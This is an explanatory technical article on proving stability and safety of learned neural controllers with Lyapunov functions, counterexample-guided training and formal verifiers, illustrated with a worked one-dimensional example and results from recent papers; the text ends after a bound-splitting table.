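# Stability guarantees for learned controllers in feedback loops with users, tools and environments

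## Feedback loops, stability and safe states

In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back to it as input. A thermostat turns on a heater, the heater warms the room, and the thermostat then reads the new temperature. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such loops, and one of its oldest questions is whether a loop settles or diverges over time. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed what became the standard method for answering it.

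Engineers now often replace hand-written control laws with *learned controllers*, which are trained models that choose actions from observations. Examples include a small neural network that flies a drone and a language model that calls software tools and reads their output. A stability guarantee is a proof that, from certain starting points, the controller and everything it acts on will together settle at a target or stay within a set of acceptable conditions. Tests alone cannot establish this, because they cover a finite number of runs, each of finite length.

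### Accuracy on a test set and behaviour in a loop

People usually judge a trained model by its accuracy on held-out examples. These examples are fixed, so the model's answer to one does not affect the next. In a feedback loop, each answer changes the world, which then supplies the next input.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how mistakes can compound in imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose the model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met. Over T steps, it would make about Tε mistakes if its inputs kept coming from the expert's recordings. When it acts for itself, it can make as many as T²ε, because a single mistake may lead to situations the recordings do not contain, where it may keep erring for all the remaining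 steps. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second. The quadratic growth is a worst case, though some problems reach it.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released driving models, which convert camera images into a planned path, only on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made from recorded human drives, the four models with available scores succeeded on 86–95% of their plans for turns. In three photorealistic simulators, where the car's own motion determines what the camera records next, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average and the best passed 68%, even though the rule for passing was laxer.

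Two further measurements bear on the cause. The researchers compared plans that one model, garage, made from the human driver's positions inside a junction with plans it made from positions it had reached by itself. The plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when they started from the human's positions and on 12% when they started from the model's own. In a second test, rotating the car by 4° towards a model's weaker side at the junction entry made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, depending on the model, while shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused almost no failures.

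Feedback does not explain the whole gap, because unfamiliar scenes matter too. For each of five models in the comparison, including one built by Gao and colleagues, the developers had used one of the three simulators for training or for reported results. These models passed 64% of the turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Scores on recordings still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and scores in a simulator with feedback, though some methods swap order. But this correlation is based on only eight methods, and Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker relation between the two kinds of test than earlier studies had. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top-ranked car completes the turn.

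Small imitation errors can compound even in an environment where disturbances die away by themselves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for continuous actions, such as steering angles, in settings where disturbances fade exponentially both with no controller and with the expert in charge. For some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert has an error in operation that exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own environment but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to tell which environment the learner faces. A smooth copy that follows the recordings closely makes one of the two loops unstable, while doing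 nothing would be stable in both but would imitate neither expert. Stability therefore depends on the controller and the environment together, and a controller that closely resembles a stable expert can still be unstable. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations avoid the problem, and in simulations so did controllers that commit to several actions at a time.

Language models show a related effect, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made at least one mistake in more than half of their runs. The models made more mistakes when the experimenters planted wrong sums in the record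 of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided this effect.

With a person in the loop, a controller can instead perform better in use than its results on recorded data suggest. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) had sixteen participants steer a cursor with muscle signals from the forearm. On recorded signals, the best controller calibrated to the participant reached 90.6% accuracy, against 73.1% for the best uncalibrated one. In use, calibrated and uncalibrated controllers did not differ significantly in how many targets people reached, and the uncalibrated ones produced straighter and steadier paths. People correct the cursor when they see it drift, and the recordings do not include those corrections.

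### The terms

The *state* of a loop is the information that, together with the loop's rules, determines what happens next, or at least the probability of each outcome. The state of a heated room consists of its temperature and whether the heater is on. The temperature alone is not enough, because a room at 20 °C will warm if the heater is on and cool if it is off.

The *closed loop* is the controller and everything it acts on, treated as one system, such as a driver and a car. The state at step t is x(t), and the action is u(t). The environment follows a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the controller π sets u(t) = π(x(t)). Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), or x(t+1) = g(x(t)) for short, where g gives the next state from the current state alone.

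An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop does not leave. A pencil lying flat on a desk is at an equilibrium, and so, in principle, is a pencil balanced on its point, but a nudge topples only the second. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions of stability. An equilibrium is *stable* in Lyapunov's sense if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is at a stable equilibrium because a slight push makes it swing only slightly, although it never stops. An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and the system also converges to it from nearby starting states, as a pendulum with friction does.

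Knowing that a loop converges from states near an equilibrium does not tell us how near they must be. The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to it. For example, a sailing boat with a heavy keel rights itself when it leans moderately but capsizes if it leans beyond some angle, which marks the edge of its region of attraction.

Some loops settle into a pattern without ever coming to rest. An *attractor* is a set of states that the loop moves towards from any starting state in a surrounding set, called its *basin*. A thermostat that switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C drives the room into a repeating cycle between those temperatures, whether the room starts cold or hot. The cycle is an attractor, although no single state in it is an equilibrium.

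A set of states is *forward-invariant* if the loop never leaves it once inside. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, one such set is all the positions and speeds at which the marble has too little energy to reach the rim.

### Lyapunov's theorem

We can prove that the marble ends up at the bottom of the bowl without calculating its path, which may be complicated. Friction only takes energy away, and the marble's energy is lowest at the bottom. Lyapunov's idea was to look for a quantity that behaves like energy in systems that may have no physical energy.

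Let x* be the target, an equilibrium of the loop x(t+1) = g(x(t)), and let S be a forward-invariant set that contains it. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state in S. In the form that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use, it has to meet three conditions:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
- V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) at every state in S, for some fixed κ greater than 0. In words, each step removes at least the fraction κ of the current value.

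If such a V exists, every path that starts in S converges to x*. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so V shrinks to zero. The proof also requires V to be small only near x*, which holds if V is continuous and S is closed and bounded.

The theorem doesn't require solving for the paths because its third condition concerns a single step. Every path is always at some state in S, and the condition applies to every state in S, so it applies to every step of every path. It is therefore enough to check the condition across one region instead of at infinitely many moments. A person can do this with algebra, and a computer can sometimes do it by search.

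Requiring V to fall by a fixed fraction at each step is convenient but not necessary. Bof and colleagues prove the result when V merely decreases at each step, provided that V and the rule g are continuous. Along a path, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so its values approach some limit c. Suppose c were above zero. The path would then stay in a closed, bounded zone some distance from the target. Because V and g are continuous, the drop in V would have a smallest value in that zone, and this value would be above zero. V would fall by at least that amount at every step and eventually drop below c, which is a contradiction, so c must be zero. The argument fails without continuity, because the drops could then become ever smaller and V could level off above zero.

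The theorem assumes a forward-invariant set, and Li and colleagues construct one from V. They choose a box of states B and a level ρ, and let S be the states in B where V is below ρ. If every step from S stays in B and reduces V by the required fraction, then the next state is also in B with V below ρ, so it is in S.

Finding a Lyapunov function V is the hard part of proving stability, and for complicated loops engineers now often train a second neural network to serve as V. A failed search doesn't show that the loop is unstable, because a V that nobody has tried may prove it stable. Proving that an equilibrium is unstable takes a separate argument, such as finding a function that grows along paths starting arbitrarily close to it.

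### A worked example

Let the state be a single number x, with target 0, and let the loop be

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

Without control, the state x grows by 20% at every step. The controller applies u = −0.5x, but the motor's force is limited, so u is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A neural network with two hidden units can compute this clipped function exactly. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) covers the general class of such loops, whose rules consist of straight pieces joined together.

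Take V = x² as the candidate. While the absolute value of x is at most 2, the push −0.5x lies within the limits, and

x(t+1) = 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x, so V(x(t+1)) = 0.49x² = 0.49V(x(t)).

Each step reduces V by 51%. The interval from −2 to 2 is forward-invariant because multiplying a point in it by 0.7 gives another point in it. The theorem therefore applies with κ = 0.51, and every trajectory that starts in this interval converges to 0.

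Above 2 the motor is at its limit, u = −1, and x(t+1) = 1.2x − 1. This rule has an equilibrium of its own where x = 1.2x − 1, which gives x = 5. Measured from there, x(t+1) − 5 = 1.2(x(t) − 5), so the distance from 5 grows by 20% at every step, on whichever side the loop started. Here are three starts, rounded to two decimals:

| Step | Start at 4 | V = x² for that start | Start at 5 | Start at 6 |
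|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 14.44 | 5.00 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 12.67 | 5.00 | 6.44 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 8.56 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 4.06 | 5.00 | 7.99 |
| 7 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 5.00 | 8.58 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.00 | 9.30 |

Starting from 4, the state decreases slowly, drops below 2 at the seventh step, and is then multiplied by 0.7 at each step. Starting from 6, it grows without bound. Negative states behave symmetrically, so the target's region of attraction is the set of states strictly between −5 and 5.

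The same V proves this for the whole region, but with a weaker rate. For x between 2 and 5, V(x(t+1)) / V(x(t)) = (1.2 − 1/x)², which is 0.9025 at x = 4, about 0.992 at x = 4.9, and 1 at x = 5. Because the ratio approaches 1 as x approaches 5, no single κ works for the entire open interval. However, any starting point in the open interval lies in a closed interval from −c to c, with c below 5, on which some κ works.

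Beyond the edge at 5, the state grows by 0.2x, which is more than 1, while the motor can remove at most 1, so no controller with this motor can bring the state back, however well it is trained. A larger region would require a stronger motor or a calmer environment. In *Respect the unstable*, Stein (2003) warned of this combination of an unstable system and limited force, and pointed out that inadequate control systems in such cases have led to deaths.

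A learned controller can score well on recorded data and still be unstable in the loop. Suppose the expert is the controller above and kept x within 0.01 of zero throughout the recordings. A copy that learned u = −0.1x instead of −0.5x is wrong by at most 0.004 on that data, but in the loop it gives x(t+1) = 1.1x(t). Starting from 0.01, the state passes 1 after 49 steps and 5 after 66, and by then even the expert could not recover it.

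### Settling, settling in the right place, and staying safe

People who call a loop "stable" may mean that it settles, that it settles where they want, or that nothing bad happens on the way. Each of these claims needs its own proof.

A feedback loop can settle in the wrong state. If the controller in the example has a constant error of 0.3, so that u = −0.5x + 0.3 near the target, then x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.3, and the state converges to 1. The function V = (x − 1)² meets every condition of the theorem, so the proof is sound, but it proves convergence to 1 instead of the intended target. Some methods prove convergence without identifying the end state. Contraction, for example, shows only that any two paths draw together. The driving tests include a case of settling in the wrong state. Gao and colleagues report that one of the six models, Alpamayo 1.5, ended 30% of its scored turns on one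 simulator by stalling, which left the car stopped short of its exit.

A loop can also be stable but unsafe. Suppose a car's steering overcorrects, so that x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), where x is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre. With V = x², each step leaves 81% of V, and the car converges to the centre from every start. But if there is a wall half a metre to the left of the centre, a car that starts 1 metre to the right will hit it, because its next position is 0.9 metres to the left. The Lyapunov proof still holds, but it only guarantees that V never rises above its starting value, which allows positions up to 1 metre to the left. To guarantee safety with V, one has to choose a level low enough that all the states below it are acceptable. Here that means starting within half a metre of the centre, since the car then never gets further than half a metre from it.

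The heated room is the opposite case. If every temperature between 15 and 25 °C is acceptable, a thermostat that cycles the room between 19 and 21 °C keeps it safe for as long as the thermostat works, even though the temperature never settles.

The *safe set* is the set of states that people have declared acceptable, and it is seldom forward-invariant. Suppose that every state between −10 and 10 in the worked example counts as safe. A loop that starts at 6 stays safe for eight steps but reaches 10.16 at the ninth. Proving safety therefore requires finding a forward-invariant set inside the safe set and restricting the starting states to it. In this example, that set can be no larger than the interval from −5 to 5. Barrier functions, which are positive inside such a set and zero on its edge, can be used to prove safety directly, without showing that the loop settles.

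Whatever method it uses, a proof about a closed loop needs four things that somebody has to write down:

- **A state.** For a drone, a dozen numbers for position, orientation and motion may do. For a language model that calls tools, the state includes the text in front of the model and also the files, accounts and people that its tools reach.
- **A rule for how the state changes.** The rule may be exact or may only give limits, but the proof holds for that rule alone. If the growth factor in the worked example were 1.6 where the engineer had assumed 1.2, the loop near the target would follow x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) and would diverge.
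- **A region.** The conclusion covers starts inside it, and someone has to make sure that the real system starts there.
- **A definition of safe.** This comes from people, and no theorem can correct it. If they forgot the wall, a valid proof can take the car through it.

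## Training a controller together with a stability certificate

In the worked example, V = x² was a guess that happened to work. Guessing gets harder as the state gains variables, and the functions people find often prove convergence only from a small region. Instead of guessing, engineers can train a neural network to serve as V. If the controller is also a neural network, they can train the two together, so that the controller learns actions that make V fall while V changes to suit the controller.

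Chang, Roohi and Gao made this approach popular with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They used a small network as V, ran a solver to search for states where V violated Lyapunov's conditions, and trained on the states it found. Most later methods follow this pattern.

### The counterexample loop

Random training data are not enough here, because a network that meets Lyapunov's conditions at a million random states may still break them somewhere in between. *Counterexample-guided training* looks for states where the current networks fail and trains on those. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, proceed as follows:

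1. They first train the controller to copy a classical linear control law, and then train V to suit that controller. Joint training from random weights often fails.
2. A search program starts from random states and moves each one, step by step, in the direction that most increases V(next state) − V(current state). A state where V fails to fall is a counterexample.
3. The counterexamples join the training data, and both networks train on them.
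4. After a fixed number of rounds, a verifier (a program that bounds the change in V over whole boxes of states) tries to prove that V falls throughout the region. If it finds further counterexamples, they join the data and training resumes.

Training minimises a loss that is zero when the conditions hold. For a state x whose next state is x⁺, it is

loss(x) = β · max(0, m(x) − V(x)) + max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ).

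The first term penalises V wherever it is below a small margin m(x), which grows with distance from the target up to a cap. The second term penalises any step in which V falls by less than δ, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The condition V = 0 at the target needs no term, because V is defined as the network's output minus its output at the target.

Training in the worked example keeps V = x² fixed, uses the controller u = −kx, and starts from the earlier bad copy, where k = 0.1. At x = 1 the next state is 1.1, so V rises from 1 to 1.21, and with δ = 0.01 the loss is 0.22. The derivative of the loss with respect to k is −2(1.2 − k) = −2.2, so a training step of size 0.1 raises k by 0.22 to 0.32. The next state is now 0.88, so V falls from 1 to 0.77 and the loss at this state is zero.

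Training can also never finish. If the engineer asks for a certificate on the interval from −6 to 6, the search will keep returning states beyond 5, where the motor is too weak for any controller to work. More training cannot remove these counterexamples, so the engineer has to ask for a smaller region.

### When the loop does not rest at the target

Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the target is an equilibrium of the closed loop. Training can easily violate this assumption, because an ordinary network will output the exact action that holds the system at the target only by luck.

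In the worked example, a constant error of 0.3 in the controller made the loop settle at 1 instead of 0. An error of 0.003 makes it settle at 0.01, which is much harder to notice. With V = x², the decrease condition fails only for x between about −0.002 and 0.01. A verifier that skipped the states within 0.05 of the target would find no violation, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the loop converges to 0.

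Verifiers usually skip a small zone around the target. The certificate V and its change both approach zero there, so a program that works with rounded numbers and loose bounds cannot determine the sign of the change. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude this zone and state that their check does not establish asymptotic stability. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) point out that certificates from the 2019 method of Chang, Roohi and Gao do not prove convergence close to the target either.

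A check without this hole would expose the error, because a loop that passes it must stay at the target. Suppose that V and the loop's rule are continuous and that V falls at every state except the target. As states approach the target, V tends to zero. V one step later is lower but never negative, so it also tends to zero, and by continuity V is zero one step after the target. Only the target has V = 0, so the loop stays there.

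The usual repair is to build the equilibrium into the controller. If N is the raw network, x* the target and u* the action that holds the system at the target, the designer uses

u(x) = N(x) − N(x*) + u*.

At x = x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*, whatever the weights are. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also keeps the output within a motor limit c: u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)). Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and at the target the formula again reduces to u*. Adding a penalty to the loss is a weaker remedy because it pushes the error towards zero without making it exactly zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's theorem assumes that the controller holds the system at the target, but their controller network lacks this correction, so somebody has to check the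 assumption separately.

Building in the equilibrium doesn't show that it is stable, so the skipped zone around it still needs a proof. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) supplies one using a second Lyapunov function. Very close to the target, a smooth loop behaves almost like a linear one, and if that linear loop is stable, solving a small optimisation problem gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for it. This function remains valid for the original loop within a radius that depends on how strongly the loop curves away from its linear approximation. If the skipped zone is small enough compared with that radius, every path that enters the zone converges. The argument is sound given a valid bound on the curvature, but the paper uses the largest value among densely sampled states, which can miss the true maximum.

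Bechihi and Kapnopoulos put the quadratic part into V itself, using V(x) = (N(x) − N(x*))² + (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), and choose the matrix P so that V provably decreases in a neighbourhood of the target x*. Their method trains only V, and requires an existing controller and the equations of the closed loop. They also assume that the target is asymptotically stable, so the method's contribution is to estimate the extent of the region of attraction.

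### Choosing the shape of V

If the form of V guarantees that V is positive away from the target, the loss does not need its first term and the verifier has one fewer condition to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several such forms.

The weights of an *input-convex network* allow it only to curve upwards. The designers set any negative values to zero and add a small multiple of the distance from the target, which makes V positive everywhere except at the target. A *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network* (PLNet) starts from a network G that keeps the distance between the outputs for any two states between μ and ν times the distance between the states. V is then half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where 0 is the target. It lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from x to the target, so it is zero only at the target.

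They tested these forms in simulation on a pendulum balanced upright and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. The controller had 177 parameters and each neural V had 321 to 342. After each successful run, the verifier checked successive rings of states around the training region, without retraining, until a check failed. The table gives the mean area of the certified region of attraction over five runs.

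| Form of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, with rings | Path | Path, with rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Input-convex network | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum, where it passed verification on the first attempt in every run, while the ordinary network needed 5.4 attempts on average. On the path task, however, a quadratic function ended with more than twice the PLNet's area. A neural V is therefore not always worth the extra effort, at least with two state variables.

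The limits on stretching also affect the certified area. In a separate series of runs on the pendulum, with μ fixed at 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the certified area from 232 to 1,511. A low ratio of ν to μ keeps the level sets of V close to circles, but if the ratio is too low, V may be too inflexible to fit the loop.

The pendulum was also easy to control. Its motor can produce 6 newton-metres of torque, about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, so it can lift the pendulum directly from any position. The method requires the system's exact equations, and the behaviour in the skipped zone is still unproved after training.

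### Letting V rise for a few steps

A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing away from the upright position to gather speed before it can get there. This makes it hard to find a V that falls at every step.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax the requirement. They start from controllers that come out of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to keep its total cost low. This training often also produces a *value function* J, which estimates the total future cost from each state. J looks like a natural Lyapunov function, since it is zero at a target that costs nothing and positive elsewhere. The difficulty comes from discounting. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the cost of each later step by a further factor γ below 1, so that

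J(x) = cost(x) + γJ(x⁺).

Without discounting (γ = 1), J falls at every step by the cost of that step. With discounting, J falls only where cost(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x), so it rises at a state where the current cost is low but the future cost is high.

Long and colleagues correct J with a second trained network and call the sum V. They then require only that V fall in a weighted average over the next M steps:

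(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. If all M later values were at least V(x), the left side would be at least V(x) too. So at least one of them must be lower. Jump to that state and apply the condition again, and the result is a series of states, never more than M steps apart, along which V keeps falling. If the controller and the system respond smoothly enough, the states in between converge as well.

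A multi-step certificate can prove stability for a wider range of discount factors γ than a one-step certificate can. For example, suppose x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with cost x² + u² at each step. The controller that minimises the total discounted cost stabilises the loop whenever γ is above 1/3. A standard one-step certificate proves this only for γ above 0.809, and a two-step certificate proves it for γ above 0.623. Longer horizons bring the limit closer to 1/3.

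Long and colleagues tested ready-made controllers on a pendulum whose motor could supply only a fifth of gravity's maximum torque, with M = 15, and on a cart that swings up a pole, with M = 20. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum and all 1,000,000 of the cart. Sampling cannot prove that the condition holds everywhere, however, and a very small set of failures can matter a great deal. In the example with the error of 0.003, V fails to fall on only about 0.3% of the interval from −2 to 2, yet every path in the interval ends in that 0.3%. Long and colleagues also left out a ball around the target, because controllers from reinforcement learning often settle near the target instead of on it.

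They obtained formal proofs only for controllers trained together with V, with fixed weights and at most three steps. Going from one step to three raised the certified volume from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, but only from 21.8 to 23.9 for path tracking and from 103.3 to 113.5 for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Verification also took longer because the verifier had to bound every intermediate state.

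The sampled tests require a simulator that can run the loop forward, while the proofs require the loop's equations. Proving safety as well as convergence adds another condition. Because V may rise for a while, the set of states below a given level of V is no longer forward-invariant, so a path may leave it before returning. The formal check therefore also requires the next M states to stay inside a larger box, and this box, rather than the level set, must lie within the safe set.

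### Learning the system from measurements

Hu and colleagues do not assume that the engineer has the full equations. They assume a known list of functions Z(x, u), such as x₁, u and x₁x₂, and an unknown matrix A that says how much each function contributes to the state's rate of change:

dx/dt = A · Z(x, u).

The engineer records the state, the action and the state's rate of change at different moments. If the records are varied enough and at least as numerous as the functions in the list, linear algebra gives A. The result is exact if the measurements have no noise. Hu and colleagues then train a controller and V on this model with the counterexample loop. Time is continuous here, so V must have a negative rate of change at every state instead of falling at each step.

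Many earlier methods of this kind obtained the controller by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do reliably. To keep the problem convex, they restricted the form of the solution, usually to a linear controller and a quadratic or polynomial V. Hu and colleagues train the two networks by non-convex optimisation and use convex optimisation only for the quadratic function near the target.

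Hu and colleagues' main physical example is a simulated magnetic levitation system. An electromagnet holds up an iron ball of about 84 grams, and the controller sets the voltage. The state consists of the magnetic flux in the coil, the gap between magnet and ball, and the ball's momentum. The target is a gap of 7 mm, and without control the ball either falls or hits the magnet. They used 50 simulated measurements to recover the model and train two networks, each with one hidden layer of 80 units. The verifier confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for gaps within 1.5 mm of the target, with similar limits on the other two variables, except for states within a radius of 0.04 of the target (in units where each limit is 1). The quadratic function covers states up to a radius of 0.062, so the two parts of the argument overlap. The region of attraction is smaller than the box the verifier checked, because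 V's level set has to fit inside that box.

Even with measurements, the engineer must know the equilibrium in advance and have a list of functions that includes every one in the true equations. Extra functions on the list do no harm. In the levitation example, Hu and colleagues calculate the equilibrium from the ball's mass and the coil's constants. They also derive a stricter condition for noisy measurements, which applies if the noise can be bounded. With or without noise, the curvature near the target remains an estimate.

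### Using V to correct a controller while it learns

A learned Lyapunov function V can also be used to adjust actions while the loop runs. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) starts from a standard adaptive controller for robot arms, which updates its estimates of the arm's physical parameters as the arm moves. A reinforcement-learning controller adds corrections to its torques, and the learned V serves as a *shield*, which changes an action just enough to make V fall.

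For a robot arm, the rate of change of V depends on the torque τ in a simple way: dV/dt = a(x) + b(x) · τ, where a is the change that happens anyway and b measures how strongly each motor affects V. The shield requires dV/dt ≤ −αV for some rate α. If a proposed torque breaks this rule, the shield replaces it with

τ − [(a + b · τ + αV) / ‖b‖²] · b,

which is the closest torque that obeys it. The formula is cheap to compute, but it has no answer where b is zero. There the motors cannot affect V, and the arm must lower V by itself. Cirrincione and Fagiolini check this on samples.

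They trained the system on a simulated two-joint arm with a varying load. At a load of 0.4 kg, in the middle of the range where it worked well, the average tracking error was 0.247 radians, against 0.417 for the adaptive controller alone. A shield with a hand-derived V reached only 0.397, so most of the gain came from the learned V. But when they varied the load under ordinary friction, the learned system did 23–28% worse than the adaptive controller at 0.8 kg and above. With no load, its error was 22 radians, more than three full turns, against 0.5 for the adaptive controller.

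The shield contributed to that failure. Where b is close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number and turns a small violation into a huge torque.

The stability theorem does not cover the version that performed best. The theorem requires the shield to enforce an extra decrease in V, large enough to offset errors in the learned model of the arm. When Cirrincione and Fagiolini added such a margin, the error at 0.4 kg was 6% higher than with the adaptive controller alone, so their best results come from a shield without one. The method also requires the arm's equations, except for effects such as friction that the model has to learn. After training, the model's largest error and the steepness of V are still estimates, and there is no proof that the arm stays in the region where those estimates apply.

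## Checking a certificate over a whole region

Counterexample-guided training ends with a function V for which the latest search found no failure. This isn't yet a proof, because a search can test only some of the infinitely many states in the region.

### What samples can prove

We return to the loop from the worked example and consider only states between 1 and 3. Let D(x) = V(x) − V(x⁺) be the drop in V = x² over one step. We want to prove that D is positive throughout the interval.

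Knowing how steep D can be lets us rule out a dip below zero between neighbouring samples, which the samples alone can't do. Here the slope of D never exceeds 2.04 in either direction, so D changes by at most 0.41 over a distance of 0.2. At the five states 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, D is at least 0.73. Every state between 1 and 3 lies within 0.2 of one of these five, so D is above 0.3 throughout this range.

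This approach becomes impractical for larger systems. For a neural network, the provable limit on steepness is often much higher than the true value, which requires a finer grid. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 points per variable, a grid has 400 points for two variables, 64 million for six, and about 4 quadrillion for twelve.

### Four kinds of checker

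*Satisfiability solvers* search for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The engineer uses one to search the region for a state where V does not fall, and if the solver proves that none exists, V passes. Z3 gives exact results for polynomials but does not support cosines. dReal supports them if every variable has a finite range, but it works to a tolerance. Sometimes it finds only that a slightly loosened version of the formulas has a solution, which neither proves nor refutes the original condition, as Cao, Song and colleagues explain in *LLM2Cert* (2026). This result is unavoidable close to the target, where V barely changes. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, who use a satisfiability solver, leave high-dimensional systems to future work, as does *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which applies dReal to loops with random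 noise.

*Mixed-integer programs* suit networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so one yes-or-no variable per unit records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. The number of combinations can double with every unit, so the method cannot handle large networks. It also has trouble with smooth controllers. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on 12 benchmark problems. The two tools based on mixed-integer programs supported only four of the problems, mainly because most of the other controllers did not use ReLU units.

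Some engineers change the loop so that the checker can handle it. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof then covers the approximation, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

*Sum-of-squares programs* show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can never be negative. To find such a decomposition, a computer solves a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem over matrices. For polynomials of degree six, the matrix has 10 rows with two variables and 455 with twelve. Some polynomials that are never negative have no such decomposition. Rounding errors can also undermine the result.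 When Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates from one tool of this kind against the exact conditions, four failed.

*Bound propagation* works on almost any expression made of standard operations, including products, sines, ReLU units and smooth network units, so one program can handle the controller, the environment's equations and V together. The bounds are always valid but often loose, so the method may fail to prove a true statement in the time available.

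### Bounding and splitting

Alpha-beta-CROWN is a bound-propagation program. As Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, it breaks an expression into elementary operations and, over a given box of states, encloses each one between two linear functions. It then works backwards from the output to the state, combining these bounds into a single linear function that lies below the expression everywhere in the box. A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, so the minimum is easy to calculate. If that minimum is above zero, the expression is positive throughout the box.

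Working with linear functions is more precise than working with ranges. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, subtracting the range from itself only shows that x − x is between −1 and 1, while keeping x as a formula gives exactly 0.

If the lowest value is not above zero, the program splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. We can do one such split by hand for the drop D between 1 and 3. The motor reaches its limit at x = 2, so for positive states the next state is

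x⁺ = 0.7x + ReLU(0.5x − 1).

Over the whole box, the input to the ReLU runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The ReLU lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the two ends, 0.25x − 0.25, so x⁺ is at most 0.95x − 0.25. The next state x⁺ ranges from 0.7 to 2.6, and on that range its square is at most 3.3x⁺ − 1.82. The current state's square, x², is at least 4x − 4, its tangent at the middle of the box. Subtracting this lower bound from the upper bound on the next state's square gives the first row of the table. The other two rows come from repeating the calculation after splitting the box at 2.

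| Box | Next state x⁺ | x² is at least | (x⁺)² is at most | D is at least | Lowest value of that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | at most 0.95x − 0.25 | 4x − 4 | 3.135x − 2.645 | 0.865x − 1.355 | −0.49 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.7x | 3x − 2.25 | 1.47x − 0.98 | 1.53x − 1.27 | 0.26 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.2x − 1 | 5x − 6.25 | 4.8x − 7.64 | 0.2x + 1.39 | 1.79 |

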